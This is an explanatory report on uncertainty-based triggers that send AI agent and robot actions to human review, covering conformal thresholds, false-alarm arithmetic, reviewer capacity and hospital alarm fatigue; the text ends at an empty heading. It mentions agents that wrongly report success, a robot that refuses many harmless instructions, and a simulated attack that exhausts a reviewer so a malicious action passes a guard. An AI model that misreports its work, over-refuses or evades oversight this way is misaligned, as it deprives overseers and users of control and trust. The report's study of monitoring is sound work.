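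A stricter limit on the miss rate requires more examples of errors. The office needs at least 9 wrong payments to set a limit of 10%, and at least 99 to set a limit of 1%. If one payment in a hundred is wrong, finding 99 means checking about 9,900 payments.

The 10% is also an average over all the sets of past errors the office might have collected. With 19 errors, there is about an 8% chance that the threshold will miss more than a fifth of future wrong payments. A larger set reduces this risk.

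### A limit on missed errors is not a limit on false alarms

This calculation uses only wrong payments, so the guarantee does not limit how many correct ones the trigger stops. If the score were random noise, the threshold would still catch 90% of the wrong payments, but only by stopping about 90% of all payments. Angelopoulos and Bates write that the guarantee of conformal prediction always holds, but that its usefulness depends on the score. When errors are rare, most alarms can be false even if the trigger stops only a small share of correct payments.

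The office could instead calibrate on correct payments, which would limit false alarms but give no guarantee about missed errors. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for robots, similarly sets its threshold from successful runs, so that at most a chosen share of new successful runs should set off an alarm at any point. The monitor that Li, Duan and colleagues trained also has a limit on false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple version that takes the highest score in each successful run and sets one threshold from these maxima.

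This threshold is unreliable when it is based on few runs. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) used 20 successful runs and a false-alarm limit of 5%, and reports that a single outlier could raise the threshold and cause the detector to miss many failures. One outlier can have this effect because, with 20 runs and a 5% limit, the standard formula sets the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores. An office that wants to limit both missed errors and false alarms needs a score that separates wrong payments from correct ones, since conformal prediction cannot add that separation.

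### KnowNo, a robot that asks when several actions remain

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, the best-known use of conformal prediction to decide when to ask a person. KnowNo is built for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Suppose a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model writes four possible actions, labelled A to D, and the software adds E for anything not listed. The model then chooses a letter, and the probability it assigns to each letter becomes that option's score. Because each score comes from a single token, the length of the action's description doesn't distort it.

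Ren and colleagues labelled the right action in 400 past scenarios and used conformal prediction to find a probability cutoff that the right action would pass in, say, 85% of new cases. The robot keeps every action above the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.2 and the actions for the two bowls have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, both remain and the robot asks which bowl the person means. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out.

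In an office kitchen, the robot asked for help in 67% of cases and planned correctly in 87%, compared with 62% when it could not ask. With GPT-3.5 in place of the original model, PaLM 2-L, the robot still planned correctly in 87% of simulated cases, but it asked for help in 86%. GPT-3.5 was biased towards options D and E, and the method compensated for the model's poorer scores by having the robot ask more often.

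The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the plan. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, because it failed to carry out some correct plans. Many of the scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the robot would probably ask for help less often in ordinary work.

### Why the steps of a run strain the guarantee

Conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones and that the order of the cases doesn't matter. The steps of a run break this assumption because each depends on the earlier ones, which is also why errors tend to cluster in the same runs.

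Ren and colleagues dealt with this by calibrating on whole runs. They scored each labelled run by the lowest probability the model gave to the right action at any step, then set one cutoff for all steps. Runs can be independent of each other even if their steps are not, so the guarantee holds for the run as a whole. But the cutoff has to be low enough for the hardest step in a run, which leaves more actions above it at ordinary steps. In a test where a robot arm sorted three toy foods, the robot completed 74% of 50 runs, against a target of 75%. It asked at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the runs.

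Calibrating on whole runs would not be enough in the accounts office. New suppliers arrive, and the provider may replace the model. A fraudster can send the same forged invoice format many times, so even separate runs may share an error. The clerk's answers also change what the agent does next, and the past runs may have had no clerk. Lin and colleagues note that older uncertainty methods often assume independent cases from one source, an assumption that seldom holds for an agent interacting with its environment. The office would therefore have to keep checking a sample of the payments the trigger lets through and recompute the threshold.

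### Refusing as a third option

KnowNo either acts or asks. Some later systems can also refuse, which makes sense if an instruction is dangerous or impossible. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) reports that the earlier robot systems with this third option did not derive their thresholds from the costs of errors. It extends the cost rule to four kinds of instruction: clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe. Carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20 units, refusing a clear one costs 4, and asking about a clear one costs 1. The robot takes the action with the lowest expected cost. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot carries it out only when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%. When the costs change, the thresholds change too, but the probabilities don't need to be refitted.

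Derner estimates the probabilities from ten sampled answers and the model's own ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. He fitted the formula to 432 labelled household instructions, then tested it on new household instructions, two new robot settings and TRUST-NAV, a set of smart-home instructions by other researchers. These are the average costs per instruction across six model configurations, along with those of a conformal rule modelled on KnowNo:

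| Test | CATWAY | Conformal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Household | 0.277 | 0.399 |
| New robot settings | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| TRUST-NAV | 0.120 | 0.105 |

The cost rule did better on the kind of instruction it was fitted to, but the difference was not significant elsewhere. The conformal rule performed well even in the new settings, where its guarantee no longer held, so a threshold can still work well without the guarantee.

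CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions, but it carried out only 72% of the clear, harmless household instructions, compared with 92% when the model simply chose between acting, asking and refusing. Derner chose the penalties rather than measuring them, so someone who finds questions more annoying might prefer the simpler method.

Only one of the six configurations, Gemma 4 31B without reasoning, returned usable token probabilities. Using only these probabilities, the cost rule averaged 0.533 on household instructions, while CATWAY averaged no more than 0.361 in any configuration. In the new robot settings, token probabilities did about as well as CATWAY for that model (0.022 compared with 0.028).

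### INSIGHT and its two kinds of labels

The most direct test of token-level uncertainty as a trigger for human help used a robot arm in a toy kitchen. Karli and colleagues controlled the arm with π0-FAST, a model that generates movements as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. Their trigger, INSIGHT, computes four values for every token: entropy, negative log-probability, and estimates of data ambiguity and of the model's lack of knowledge. A small classifier with about 300,000 parameters takes these values in order and estimates, before the arm moves, whether the robot needs help at that step.

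Karli and colleagues recorded 160 runs of four tasks, such as lifting a carrot or putting corn in a pot, and labelled them in two ways. For step labels, a person marked every step whose movement did not contribute to the task. This is slow and involves some judgement. Run labels record only whether the run succeeded. A classifier trained on run labels learns that a failed run contains at least one step that needed help, but not which one.

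Both classifiers were compared with conformal thresholds on entropy and perplexity that should miss at most 20% of the cases needing help. The table covers the classifiers and the entropy threshold set from step labels. In the columns for runs, a trigger counts as correct if it fires at any point in a run that fails.

| Trigger | Precision, steps | Recall, steps | Precision, runs | Recall, runs |
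|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, step labels | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Classifier, run labels | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Entropy threshold | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The entropy threshold met its target, with a recall of 0.82 on steps. But its precision was 0.32, which is barely better than stopping the robot at random, since the published figures imply that about 28% of all steps needed help. The threshold stopped the robot on roughly two thirds of the steps that needed no help, compared with about 8% for the classifier trained on step labels. These false alarms added up over a whole run, so the threshold flagged every run, and its precision of 0.45 on runs is just the share of runs that failed.

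The problem here is average entropy as a score, not conformal prediction. Karli and colleagues could have set a conformal threshold on the classifier's output, which might have combined a guarantee with far fewer false alarms. They attribute the classifier's advantage to the order of the token values, which an average discards. But the classifier also had four values per token and learned from labels, so the comparison does not show how much the order contributed.

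The triggers also differed in when and how often they prompted human review. Here the entropy threshold came from run labels, which made the entropy trigger much less sensitive. The runs lasted about 15 steps.

| Trigger | First request in failed runs | Requests per successful run | Requests per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, step labels | Step 5.6 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| Classifier, run labels | Step 7.9 | 0.12 | 1.6 |
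| Entropy threshold, run labels | Step 6.9 | 0.46 | 1.7 |

The classifier trained on step labels triggered requests earliest, but it did so at almost half of the steps in failed runs. The one trained on run labels rarely interrupted a successful run. Its recall on steps was only 0.19, but it triggered at least one request in 73% of the failed runs, and one may be enough for a person to rescue a run. It could be the better trigger for a clerk with little time, as long as the request comes before the payment.

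### What happened under changed conditions

Karli and colleagues then recorded 469 runs with objects in new positions and some objects that the robot had never seen. The triggers still relied on the original 160 runs. These are the results on steps:

| Trigger | Precision, original | Recall, original | Precision, changed | Recall, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, step labels | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
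| Classifier, run labels | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Entropy threshold, step labels | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The best classifier now missed more than half of the steps that needed help. The entropy threshold's recall fell below the 0.80 it was meant to achieve, and its precision rose only because the robot needed help more often, at about 43% of the steps. When Karli and colleagues trained and tested on both sets of runs together, the step-label classifier had a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.78, so training on examples from the new conditions probably recovered much of the lost performance.

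They also tried the classifiers on 500 simulated runs with different tasks and a separately trained version of the robot model. The classifier trained on step labels from the original 160 runs detected 39% of the failed runs, and one trained on all 629 real runs detected 72%. A classifier trained on the simulated runs detected 91%, even though its labels covered only whole runs, not steps. If the accounts office changes its model, a few hundred runs from the new model, marked as successful or failed, may therefore be more useful than step labels from the old one.

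### Getting labels for a learned trigger

Run labels cause more trouble when a detector treats every step of a failed run as a failure. SAFE does this, so it learns to treat many early steps as failures even though the robot was still working normally. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) shows examples where SAFE raises the alarm too early or too late as a result. The FailureSpot detector first learns from rough signs of trouble, such as a frozen arm or plans that contradict each other from one moment to the next. A person then labels the steps of only the runs where the detector is most uncertain. This improved detection of both failing steps and failing runs for three robot models.

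Language models can do much of the labelling for agents that use tools. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), two models labelled each tool call "execute", "ask" or "refuse", and the researchers settled disagreements. "Ask" covers permissible actions whose purpose or target is unclear, such as a payment to one of two suppliers with similar names. The researchers checked the whole test set by hand, and agreement between people was 92%. These labels describe the action itself, so they can mark an unclear payment even when the agent gives every token a high probability.

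A developer can also build the cost rule into the classifier during training. *PACT* (2026), a system for robots that assist people, trains its classifier with a penalty for each error that a question would have prevented and a smaller, fixed penalty for each question. In any given situation, the training penalty is lowest if the robot asks exactly when the expected penalty for not asking exceeds the penalty for asking. A company that later changes its costs would have to train the classifier again.

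## How many requests would be false alarms

When an agent rarely fails, most requests from an uncertainty trigger are false alarms, even if its score is fairly good. How many depends on the trigger's recall *R*, the base rate of failures *π* and the false-alarm rate *F*, which is the share of sound tasks (those that would succeed) that the trigger flags. The trigger correctly flags a share *πR* of all tasks and wrongly flags a share (1 − *π*)*F*, so

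precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

Most review requests can be false alarms even when a detector's false-alarm rate is 10%. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a detector that combines an agent's internal activations, tool errors and text. At that false-alarm rate, it caught 63% of the failed runs. They calculate that 25% of the runs it flagged would be real failures if 5% of all runs failed, and 6% would be if 1% failed.

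### A thousand tasks

An AUROC alone does not determine the false-alarm rate at a given recall, so the calculation needs an assumption about how the scores are distributed. *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* describes a common one, in which the scores of sound and failing tasks follow two normal distributions with the same spread. If their averages are *d*′ standard deviations apart, then

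AUROC = Φ(*d*′/√2) and *R* = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*F*) + *d*′),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Suppose the accounts office sets its threshold to catch 80% of failing tasks. The best AUROC that Li, Duan and colleagues reached with combined scores was 0.73, which corresponds to a *d*′ of 0.87. At that level, the trigger also flags 49% of the sound tasks. If 300 of 1,000 tasks fail, the clerk gets 240 useful requests and 343 false alarms, a precision of 41%. If only 20 fail, the clerk gets 16 useful requests and 480 false alarms, a precision of 3%.

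The same calculation for a weaker and a stronger score gives:

| AUROC | Sound tasks flagged | False requests, 30% fail | Precision, 30% fail | False requests, 2% fail | Precision, 2% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 69% | 480 | 33% | 672 | 2% |
| 0.73 | 49% | 343 | 41% | 480 | 3% |
| 0.85 | 27% | 186 | 56% | 261 | 6% |

At a failure rate of 2%, even the strongest of these scores produces about 16 false alarms for each useful request. The AUROC would have to be about 0.98 for half of the requests to be useful.

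A higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes the trigger miss more failures. With an AUROC of 0.73 and a recall of 50%, the clerk gets 10 useful requests and 189 false ones. With a recall of 20%, the clerk gets 4 useful requests and 43 false ones. Precision is still only 9%, and the trigger misses 16 of the 20 failures.

Precision depends on recall and the false-alarm rate only through their ratio:

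precision / (1 − precision) = *π*/(1 − *π*) × *R*/*F*.

At a failure rate of 2%, the first factor is 1/49, so a trigger must be 49 times as likely to flag a failing task as a sound one for half of its requests to be useful. With an AUROC of 0.73 and a recall of 80%, the ratio is 1.6. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tested tools that look for invented references in scientific papers, reports a precision of about 16% for the best independent tool at a 2% base rate. That means about five false alarms for every real one, even though the implied ratio of about nine is far better than that of the accounts office's trigger.

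Some benchmarks now report precision at a realistic base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, and assumes that 8% of cases are unethical. Its targets are recall of at least 75% and precision of at least 70%, which would require an AUROC of about 0.97 under the normal model. None of the models it tested met both.

### How much the assumptions matter

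*Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* warns that real data may not follow the normal model. The results also depend on the assumption of equal spread. At an AUROC of 0.73, catching 80% of the failures means flagging 62% of the sound tasks if the scores of failing tasks vary twice as much as those of sound tasks, and 40% if the scores of sound tasks vary twice as much. At a failure rate of 2%, though, precision is between 2.6% and 4.0% either way.

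The detector that Naagarajan and Streif tested provides a rough check on the normal model. For the detector's AUROC of 0.86, the model predicts a recall of 60% at a false-alarm rate of 10%, close to the measured 63%. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the model predicts 45%, but the measured recall was 58%. The false-alarm rates are imprecise because they come from only 21 successful runs.

The calculation also counts every flagged failure as a useful request. But the clerk can't help with some failing tasks, such as the one where the supplier never sent an invoice, so an answer would change the result in an even smaller share of requests.

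### Why a better agent makes the trigger less precise

If the company replaces an agent that fails at 30% of its tasks with one that fails at 2%, and the scores of sound and failing tasks are distributed as before, the number of useful requests falls by 93%, from 240 to 16. The total number of requests falls by only 15%, from 583 to 496, because most requests come from sound tasks, and there are now more of those.

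*Why better operators receive worse warnings* describes the same effect in people who run industrial processes. A skilled operator prevents many of the events that should set off a warning, so a larger share of the remaining warnings are false. An experiment with a process control task confirmed this. An agent can have the same effect on its own trigger. If it learns to open both invoices whenever two look alike, it prevents the wrong payments that the trigger would have caught, but its uncertainty may still be high when it notices the similar invoices.

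To keep a precision of 41% with the better agent, the trigger would have to flag only 2.3% of the sound tasks instead of 49%, while still catching 80% of the failures. A better agent might be more certain on routine invoices, which would reduce false alarms. But its remaining errors might be mostly confident ones, and the trigger would then catch a smaller share of them. The office can't assume either, so after each change of model it would have to measure again what share of sound tasks the trigger flags and what share of failures it catches.

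### Many checks in one run

So far the trigger has checked each task once, for example just before the payment. If it checks every step, and each check has an independent chance *f* of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a sound run of *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ:

| False-alarm rate per step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4% | 15% | 33% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
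| 5% | 40% | 87% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The top and bottom rows use rates that Anthropic measured on its employees' use of Claude Code. The fast first stage of its command classifier flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full classifier blocked 0.4%. Runs of these lengths are common. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical Claude Code session has about four user prompts, and each prompt leads to around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100.

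False alarms probably cluster within runs, since an unusual invoice can raise the score at several steps. Clustering reduces the number of runs that the trigger interrupts, but not the average number of requests. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, 1,000 sound runs of 40 steps still produce about 400 false requests.

Lowering the false-alarm rate per step also means catching fewer bad steps. To leave 90% of sound 40-step runs uninterrupted, the office would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per step if the checks are independent. At that rate, under the normal model, a score that separates good and bad steps with an AUROC of 0.73 would catch only about 3% of the bad steps.

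In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked through a similar case in computer security. A small network might log 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that catches both but also flags one harmless event in 1,000 raises about 100 false alarms a day, so its precision is about 2%. To reach 66% precision, it would have to flag no more than one harmless event in 100,000. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same argument about cars, where most warnings would be false even from a sensitive system with few false alarms per trip.

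A developer can keep false alarms from accumulating over a run by limiting the share of successful runs that set off any alarm, as the robot failure detector SAFE does. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety margin for small samples to such a limit. To be 95% sure that no more than 10% of successful runs set off an alarm, a developer needs data from at least 29 successful runs. A 1% limit requires at least 299.

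*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) applied a limit of this kind to an agent that operated a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks. The alarm caught 42.3% of the failures, with a median of 31 steps still to go, and went off in 6.6% of the successful runs. About 61% of alarms therefore came in runs that failed, but at the same rates this share would be only 12% for an agent that failed 2% of its tasks. The alarm relied on signs such as the amount of text the agent wrote and phrases like "going in circles". Token probabilities did not predict failure on these tasks.

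The office can also make fewer checks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate comes from Claude's own classification of nearly a million actions. At that rate, there would be about one irreversible action in every three 40-step runs, so checking only those actions would remove over 99% of the opportunities for a false alarm. But it would miss the earlier steps where the clerk's help might do more good.

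### A reviewer with limited time

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the limit on a reviewer's time as an inequality. If *V* is the number of outputs to review in a period, *L* the time that a proper review takes and *C* the time available, then

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

When the left side is larger, the reviewer leaves some outputs unreviewed or spends less time on each, so more errors go undetected.

The accounts office has 200 invoices a day, or 1,000 in a five-day week. If a careful review takes three minutes and the clerk has two hours a day for reviews, the clerk can do 200 a week. At a 2% failure rate, the trigger with an AUROC of 0.73 and a recall of 80% sends 496 requests a week, which would take almost 25 hours to review. If the clerk answers them in order of arrival until the time runs out, the reviews cover six or seven of the 16 failures the trigger flagged.

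The office would do better to start from the 200 reviews. Naagarajan and Streif advise setting the threshold from the number of alerts staff can handle. If the office sends only the 200 payments with the highest scores, then under the normal model the clerk sees 10 of the 20 failures and 190 false alarms. This assumes payments can wait to be ranked. If each payment has to go out immediately, the office can set a threshold that flags about 20% of payments, but the number of requests will vary from day to day.

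When review capacity is fixed, recall falls as the agent takes on more work. If the office doubles its volume to 2,000 invoices a week and the clerk can still review only 200, the trigger can flag 10% of invoices instead of 20%. The clerk then sees 13 of 40 failures instead of 10 of 20, and unreviewed failures rise from 10 to 27. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends capping each reviewer's load and, when requests exceed the cap, slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers.

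The office can also compare scores at the number of reviews it can handle. This is more practical than using AUROC, which also averages over thresholds that would request more reviews than that. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for runs in which an agent had wrongly reported success, and compared detectors that each sent the same number of runs to a person. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these runs as the best language-model judge.

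An attacker can deliberately use up the reviewer's capacity. In Turan's simulation, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let a malicious action through 40% of the time when the attacker put 50 harmless ones before it. With a guard that escalated 26% of routine actions, the attacker needed more than 100 harmless actions to succeed at all. These figures follow from the simulation's assumption that the reviewer becomes less reliable. A fraudster could try the same thing on the accounts office by sending dozens of confusing but legitimate-looking invoices before the forged one.

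### Whether a false alarm is cheap

A precision of 3% is not in itself a reason to reject a trigger. If the clerk can dismiss each false alarm in 10 seconds, the 480 false requests take 80 minutes a week. Even careful reviews can be worth their cost. If each costs €2 and the clerk catches half of the errors, the 496 requests cost €992 and prevent eight wrong payments, so the reviews save money if a wrong payment costs the company more than €124 on average.

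A false alarm causes little disruption when no person has to review it. When Anthropic's classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way to continue. The user hears about the blocks only after three in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic notes that a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would be a serious problem in long tasks if every false alarm ended the session.

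When a clerk does have to look, the reply depends on quick reviews catching nearly as many errors as careful ones. Suppose a wrong payment costs €1,000 on average. At the same hourly cost, 10-second reviews of all 496 requests cost €55 instead of €992, but the €937 saved is less than the cost of one wrong payment. If careful reviews catch 50% of the errors, quick ones have to catch at least 44% to be no more expensive overall. This may be realistic if the request shows two account numbers that should match. It is much less likely if the clerk has to open the mailbox and work out which of two invoices the supplier meant.

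The reply also depends on the clerk staying just as attentive when 97 of every 100 requests are false. Axelsson expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to learn to ignore all alarms, even with enough time to investigate each one. He had no experiments from computer security and relied on research in power stations and factories. If the false alarms reduced the clerk's catch rate from 50% to 10%, the office would miss about six more wrong payments a week. At €1,000 each, those payments would cost about €13 per false alarm, compared with 11 cents for the 10 seconds the clerk takes to dismiss it.

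## How people respond to alarms in laboratories and hospitals

People respond less often and more slowly to alarms that are usually false, but the size of the effect varies widely. It is strongest when people can't check an alarm or are too busy to do so. Hospital researchers use the term "alarm fatigue" for slower, weaker or absent responses after many alarms that needed no action. A clerk is clearly at risk of this if 97 of every 100 review requests are false alarms. But the clerk can open the invoice to check, and in experiments, being able to check alarms greatly reduced the effect.

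### Responding as often as alarms are true

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with cockpit alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or to none.

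Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true. Someone who responds to 25 at random will answer about 6 true alarms and 19 false ones, and so make the right choice about 62 times. Someone who ignores every alarm will be right 75 times. If a missed alarm does far more harm than an unnecessary response, it is best to respond to all 100. Whatever the relative harms, either ignoring every alarm or responding to every alarm is at least as good as responding to a random quarter.

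*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* found that people kept matching even when it cost them money and there was no pattern to exploit. Once someone described the better strategy to them, many of these people rated it as superior. A clear rule about which requests to check might therefore help a clerk more than being told to be careful.

The nursing paper *Assessment of nurses interventions in the Management of Clinical Alarms* (Meng’anyi, Omondi and Muiva, 2017) quotes a similar claim, that staff respond to about 90% of alarms from a system they consider 90% reliable and about 10% of alarms from one they consider 10% reliable.

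It is misleading to describe individuals as matching, or responding to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 people in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. In each experiment, five groups worked with alarms that were true 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the time. In the first experiment, nobody could check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, the group with 10% precision responded to about 16% of alarms, which looks like matching.

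The average did not show how much people's habits differed. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true at most half the time, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some, and three responded to practically all. Similarly, if one of an office's two clerks read every request and the other read almost none, their average would not describe either of them.

### When people can check an alarm

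The later experiments are closer to the clerk's situation. In the second one, 80 people could open an image that showed for certain whether an alarm was true. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on another task that also earned points.

Checking became the most common response in every group except the one with 90% precision. Only two of the 32 people whose alarms were true 10% or 30% of the time ignored more than half of them in the second half of the experiment. People whose alarms had 10% precision made the right decision on 98% of them. So low precision does not by itself make people stop checking.

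This checking took time from the other task. In the three groups with the lowest precision, people completed an average of 60.5 orders for chemicals, compared with 74.7 in the first experiment. They also checked more than the payments justified. They lost the same number of points for a needless response as for a missed problem, but were much more willing to risk a needless response. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may find it more acceptable to act on a false alarm than to ignore a real one.

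In the third experiment, a check took about 14 seconds, and people checked only slightly less often. In the fourth, they had a second task to do alongside the alarms and the orders. People whose alarms had 10% precision now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. When precision was 30%, checking was still the most common response. Having other work to do may reduce checking more than a somewhat longer check does, although the experiments did not compare equal amounts of extra work.

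These results are only partly encouraging for the accounts office. The participants made at most 200 decisions after practice, while the clerk would face almost 500 requests every week. The office's precision of 3% is also below the lowest value tested. Participants could resolve every doubt by looking at the image, whereas a clerk can study two invoices for three minutes and still choose the wrong one.

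### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

An alarm system also affects what people do when it is silent. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, distinguished two forms of trust. Compliance means acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance means taking no precautions as long as it doesn't. In the experiment behind this distinction, students looked for visual signals with the help of a warning indicator. Meyer found that they adjusted only partly to how informative the warnings were and kept responding to uninformative ones until the end of the experiment.

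Compliance should depend on precision, and reliance should depend on the negative predictive value, which is the share of cases without an alarm in which nothing is wrong. In the earlier example with 20 wrong invoices in 1,000, four of the 504 payments that the trigger lets through are wrong, so the negative predictive value is 99.2%. The clerk has good reason to relax about these payments, but mostly because the agent makes few errors. Even without a trigger, 98% of the payments would be right.

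Reliance can fall quickly after a few misses. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people almost never checked silent cases when the negative predictive value was 98%, but they checked about 40% of them when it was 93%. The two groups' alarms also differed in precision, so misses may not explain the whole difference. In the fourth experiment, which included an additional task, the group at 93% checked only about 9%. A clerk who discovers two wrong payments that the trigger missed might start checking unflagged payments too, if there is time, which would defeat the purpose of the trigger.

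### False alarms compared with misses

Choosing a threshold means trading false alarms against misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested which error harms people's performance more. In the study, 32 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its permitted range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials.

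One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The other two had alarms that were right in 48 of the 80 trials but made opposite kinds of error. The detection score *d*′ here measures how well the person, with or without an alarm, told failures from normal readings.

| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Detection, *d*′ | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
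| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Many false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Many misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

The students who got many false alarms did worse on the gauge than those whose alarm had many misses, and worse than those with no alarm. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, but they took 1.69 seconds to respond to one, compared with 0.41 seconds for the group with a perfect alarm, apparently because they looked at the gauge again first. They also agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

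False alarms seemed to reduce reliance as well. This alarm never missed a failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge while the alarm was silent, but they followed the target less accurately even before anything had happened. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and may conclude that the whole system is unreliable.

Manzey and colleagues found no such effect on reliance. The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. Manzey and colleagues counted responses and deliberate checks, while the other study measured joystick errors, which can also reveal a quick glance at the gauge.

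The experiment measured attention and accuracy in a task where half of the trials contained a failure, so it doesn't show that false alarms would do more harm than misses in the accounts office. A miss there can cost €4,800, while reading a false request takes a few minutes. The more worrying result is that performance fell below that of people with no alarm even though 56% of the alarms were true. The office can expect a far lower share.

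### How many hospital alarms need action

The largest counts of alarms in real work come from intensive care units. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 patients in five units over 31 days. Most of the 2,558,760 alarms were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Nurses with research training reviewed 12,671 alarms that warned of six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false.

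More recent figures are no lower. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, with over 80% needing no clinical action. The counts aren't directly comparable because studies cover different devices and only some include silent messages.

Hospitals began to address alarm fatigue partly because patients had died. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after repeated alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

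Summaries of these counts usually combine false alarms with true alarms that call for no treatment. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that up to 85–99% of alarms are "false or clinically insignificant". A false alarm signals something that isn't happening, such as a stopped heart when the patient is brushing their teeth. Drew and colleagues also found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, but 93% of the episodes were too short to treat.

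*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) reports that staff in a children's intensive care unit classified 2,176 alarms over seven days. They judged 68% of the alarms false and attributed another 26% to their own handling of the patient or equipment. Only 5% led to a change in treatment.

False alarms and true alarms about harmless events need different remedies, because better detection can remove only the false ones. Similarly, a more accurate uncertainty score would not prevent requests for human review about harmless doubts, such as which of two copies of an invoice to open.

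It is also hard to tell afterwards whether an alarm needed action. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, 67% of the lower-priority alarms for oxygen levels ended without anyone silencing them. The monitor's records couldn't show whether the baby had recovered unaided or a nurse had given more oxygen. An office that counts every flagged payment it approves as a false alarm would have a similar problem, because some approvals may follow a useful check and others may be mistakes.

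### How quickly nurses respond

*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) used about 210 hours of video to measure how quickly nurses responded to alarms, which counts of alarms don't show. Of the clinical alarms, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. When nurses were outside a patient's room, they took longer to respond if they had been exposed to more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours.

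This delay is better evidence of alarm fatigue than a count, but it may have another explanation. A nurse who has just answered 30 needless alarms from one patient has learned that the patient is stable or that a sensor is loose, so responding more slowly to the next alarm may be a sensible use of time. The video doesn't show the reason for the delay, which is dangerous only if the next alarm is real.

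Average response times can also overstate how quickly nurses respond when an alarm calls them away from other work, because the averages may include alarms that sound while a nurse is already in the room. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* found that this was the case for 35% of critical alarms in a neonatal unit. The care the nurses were giving probably caused many of those alarms.

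### Warnings that doctors override

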